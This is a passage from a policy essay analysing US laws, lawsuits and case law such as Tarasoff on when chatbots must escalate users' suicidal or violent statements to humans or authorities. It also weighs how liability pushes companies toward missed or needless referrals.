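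Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue for actual harm. A needless alert to a parent carries no specific penalty, but the law does not require notice that would put the child at risk of serious harm.

The duty to act on an imminent threat begins only when the operator "determines" that one exists, which could reward operators for not looking closely. Independent audits may limit this problem. The first are due by 2029, though operators with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032.

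A different California bill would have required a person to make the decision. Under the version in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), the chatbot would have displayed a warning and the 988 number after a first credible statement of intent to harm oneself or others. A second such statement within 72 hours would have stopped the chatbot from replying until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation, decided what to do and recorded the reasons. The bill stalled after its author cancelled the final committee hearing in June 2026.

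A large company could have afforded the review. An estimated 1.5 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a fifth of them are American, a ninth of those are Californian, and a third of those make a second statement within three days, about 50 full-time moderators could review every case at ten minutes each. The pause is harder to defend because the bill set no deadline for the review, so a person who had twice said that they wanted to die could have waited hours for any reply beyond a notice with a phone number.

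CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. It argued that the definition could capture speech from people who were not in crisis, that human review could invade users' privacy, and that vague standards would invite costly lawsuits. The association's members have an interest in avoiding those lawsuits, but its first point is a real concern about unnecessary referrals, which the bill did not penalize.

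### New York's limits on asking

New York has required companion chatbots to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts since its 2025 law took effect. A law signed in October 2026, effective January 2027, restricts what chatbots may do with minors. According to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026), the prohibited features include asking about a minor's emotions beyond what is needed to respond directly to the prompt, and drawing on what the minor said about their mental health more than 12 hours earlier or in an earlier session.

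The rules aim to stop chatbots from building emotional dependence. Read literally, however, they could discourage companies from letting an agent ask a teenager who hints at despair whether they are thinking of suicide, or remember last week's mention of an attempt. Asking was the best first step over a wide range of probabilities in the earlier example, and a past attempt is among the strongest predictors of another. A company could argue that the question is a direct response to the hint. Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) quotes Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who says the broad wording leaves it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. Because the state attorney general can sue over violations, a cautious company may prevent its agent from asking.

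### Illinois and the FDA

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since August 2025, bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and keeping records, but may not let it communicate with clients therapeutically, make independent therapeutic decisions, or "detect emotions or mental states". Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials not presented as therapy.

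The Act's ban on detecting mental states could cover a tool like Cerebral's, which searched patients' messages for signs of crisis and alerted a human. It would be odd if a clinic had to switch off such a detector while a companion chatbot in California was required to have one. A clinic could argue that finding an urgent message is not detecting a mental state, but relying on that argument would be risky, and the Act has no explicit exception for safety.

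The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. Low-risk products that only promote general wellness largely escape this oversight, so a maker's claims about a chatbot can matter as much as what people use it for. When the agency's digital health advisory committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health in November 2025, the FDA had not authorized any and had no general rule on when they should escalate. A maker seeking authorization must show that its own product is reasonably safe and effective, which would give the agency a chance to examine both missed crises and needless escalations. After authorization, makers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to. These reports are much more likely to include a missed crisis than a needless escalation.

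From July 2027, Adam's Law in California requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat a child's mental health, unless the chatbot is designed for that purpose and regulated under both FDA law and the federal health privacy law.

| Rule | Detection | Referral message | Human handoff | Error it mainly penalizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Implied | Required | Not required | Missed escalation |
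| California, Adam's Law (children, from July 2027) | Implied | Required | Not required; parental notice or direct 988 access if danger is imminent | Missed escalation |
| Oregon, SB 1546 (from January 2027) | Required | Required | Not required; further intervention if statements continue | Missed escalation |
| New York, 2025 law | Required | Required | Not required | Missed escalation |
| Illinois, Public Act 104-0054 | Restricted in therapy | Not required | A licensed professional must conduct therapy | Neither; it penalizes unlicensed therapy |
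| FDA device rules | No general rule | No general rule | No general rule | Neither directly; injury reports favour misses |

### Lawsuits over messages that nobody escalated

Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their complaint alleges that the company's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nobody intervened. If the scores above 90% were roughly calibrated, they far exceeded every threshold discussed so far, including the 34% for a welfare check. OpenAI has replied that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be true, because a system can repeatedly show a hotline number without alerting a human.

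The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), an official analysis of the stalled bill, lists more than a dozen cases in which a chatbot allegedly contributed to self-harm, suicide or violence. One concerns a 26-year-old man in Florida who described to ChatGPT the last steps of his plan, including a call to the police just before he pulled the trigger. Nobody alerted the authorities, and he died.

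The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, sued OpenAI in October 2026. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they allege that 23 days before he died, he asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and that OpenAI alerted neither them nor the authorities. OpenAI's parental alerts go only to parents with linked accounts, so the case also raises the question of what a company owes a child whose parents never linked accounts.

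The clearest dispute over a known alert concerns violence against others. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in and around Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems had flagged her account eight months earlier for activity related to gun violence. The company closed the account but did not tell the police, and she opened another. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended alerting the Canadian police, but the team responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI says it is "absolutely false" that its head of global affairs was involved in the decision, and denies that public relations played any part. Closing the account was easy for the company, but it did not reduce the danger, and OpenAI could no longer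 monitor what she wrote there.

Such cases look easier in hindsight than they were. A court sees the flagged messages that came before a death, but not those from other people who were never going to hurt anyone. A threshold low enough to report this account might have sent the police to many of those people. That defence would be weak, however, if the plaintiffs can prove that trained investigators read the conversations and found a credible threat, because the dispute would no longer be about a classifier's score.

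None of these disputes has yet produced a settled rule on escalation:

| Case | Status |
|---|---|
| Family of Sewell Setzer, 14, against Character.AI | Settled in January 2026 |
| Seven Tumbler Ridge suits against OpenAI, filed in April 2026 | OpenAI asked the court in September to dismiss them, arguing that British Columbia is a better venue |
| Thirty more Tumbler Ridge suits | Filed in September 2026 |
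| Habib family against OpenAI | Filed in October 2026 |
| Eight state attorneys general against OpenAI | Filed separately on 14 October 2026 |

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states coordinated their suits and share the same lawyers. A settlement like Character.AI's compensates a family and may frighten other companies, but it does not establish when they should have escalated. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families in a San Francisco courtroom who are still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

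### Alerts that companies added afterwards

OpenAI changed its alerts soon after the Raines sued. At the time, it said it might report imminent threats against other people to the police, but was not reporting self-harm cases out of respect for users' privacy. About a month later, it launched parental controls with alerts about teenagers in acute distress. In May 2026, it added Trusted Contact for adults. Business Standard's *OpenAI to alert 'Trusted Contact' if it detects potential self-harm risk* describes lawsuits from bereaved families as background to the launch. It also reports that Meta had announced in February that it would alert parents when teenagers repeatedly search Instagram for suicide-related terms.

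The order of events suggests that legal and public pressure mattered, though OpenAI may have already planned some of these changes. With Trusted Contact, OpenAI also tries to limit both errors through human review and advance consent. But many people who need the feature will not have turned it on. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) points out that setup may be difficult for someone already in crisis.

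Character.AI instead reduced its exposure by barring users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, after several lawsuits. This prevents those conversations from causing harm, but the company also won't detect a crisis in a teenager who would have confided in a chatbot, and nobody knows where those teenagers went.

### The duty to protect

Therapists have worked with a legal threshold like this for fifty years. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months later he killed her.

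In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect an intended victim if they determine, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Because of the words "should have", a therapist cannot escape the duty by failing to assess the danger. The operator's duty under Adam's Law to act on an imminent threat has no equivalent wording.

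The defendants in *Tarasoff* argued that therapists predict violence badly and would issue many needless warnings. The court found that risk acceptable because warnings might save lives. It was weighing the harm of false alarms against the harm of missed threats, but it did not say how many needless warnings one life would justify. California later narrowed the rule, so a therapist there is now generally liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, and is protected after making reasonable efforts to warn both the victim and the police. Other states have different rules, and some permit a warning without requiring one.

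The duty to warn does not automatically extend to suicide. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeal court refused to require a psychiatrist to warn the parents of a suicidal patient, partly to protect confidentiality. Therapists must still take reasonable care of suicidal patients, which can include arranging a hospital stay, and can face a malpractice claim if they don't.

*Tarasoff* probably does not directly cover an automated agent. The duty arises from the relationship between a therapist and a patient, and a chatbot has neither a licence nor legal responsibility of its own. California's supreme court held in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) that church counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to refer a suicidal man to a professional. A chatbot company can argue that it resembles those counsellors more than it resembles a therapist.

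The families have good answers. Unlike a church with its pastors, a company designs its chatbot, and it can be sued over a defective product or ordinary negligence without relying on *Tarasoff*. A company that monitors conversations and promises to respond may also take on a duty if people rely on that promise. After a worrying answer, Sona told users that a team member would be in touch. A service that sends such a message on a Saturday with no clinician on duty might be in a worse legal position than one that promises nothing.

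### When a clinician overrides an alert

A clinician who reads an alert and decides not to act is normally judged by whether a reasonable colleague could have made the same decision. The software's score will be evidence on that question but does not settle it. The employer usually shares liability for its staff's negligence, and may be negligent itself if it sends them more alerts than they can read. The software company could be liable if the alert was late or misleading. Illinois has a stricter rule for the limited AI assistance it allows, under which the licensed professional keeps full responsibility for the system's outputs.

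This arrangement encourages clinicians to escalate defensively as well. A clinician who wrongly overrides an alert may have to explain the decision in court, but following a needless alert rarely requires an explanation. Suppose a service sets its detector's threshold at 1% because it expects clinicians to filter the flags. If they fear blame for overriding the software, they will pass most of the flags on, and a threshold meant for silent review will determine who gets a phone call or a police visit. A written reason for each decision, as the stalled California bill required, could protect a careful clinician. It would help more if the service reviewed a sample of unnecessary escalations as critically as it reviews misses.

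### Does liability make people safer?

Without liability, a company could save money by ignoring people in crisis. The prospect of a lawsuit gives it a reason to buy a better detector, hire clinicians and fix dead hotline links, all of which can reduce misses without adding unnecessary referrals. This argument is consistent with OpenAI's new alerts and with Transluce's finding that recent models connect people with human support more often than older ones, although the models also improved at nearly everything else over those years.

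The opposing argument is that lawsuits make companies pay for only one of the two errors, failing to refer. Doubling the company's expected liability in the first example to the full $4,000 would lower its threshold from 1% to 0.5%, because it would still pay only $20 per referral. To raise the threshold to 5%, the company would also have to bear the other $180 per referral, for example by paying crisis lines for the contacts it sends them and compensating users harmed by mistaken referrals. The standard hotline messages that Kaveladze and colleagues criticize may be defensive referrals of this kind, but a developer might also write them because it sincerely believes that a chatbot should not handle a crisis.

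The evidence from medicine is better. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compared active-duty members of the US armed forces, who could not sue over care in military hospitals, with other patients there, who could. Immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. This suggests that liability leads doctors to provide some care of little value, though the study covered hospital treatment in general, not psychiatric referrals.

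Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, tested the duty to protect more directly by comparing American states that adopted it at different times. Homicide rates were about 5% higher than expected after states required therapists to warn potential victims. Patients may have stopped disclosing violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. An effect this large is hard to believe because people in therapy probably commit only a small share of homicides, and other differences between the states could explain it. Still, the result suggests that a rule meant to prevent missed escalations can cause them by discouraging disclosure.

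No comparable study exists for chatbots, but researchers could do one because the new laws take effect at different times in different states. They could compare, before and after each law takes effect, how often chatbots show a crisis message, how many users click on it, and whether people who received one mention suicidal thoughts again later. Companies would need to share that data by state, along with a random sample of conversations that received no message, neither of which will be in California's annual count of referrals.
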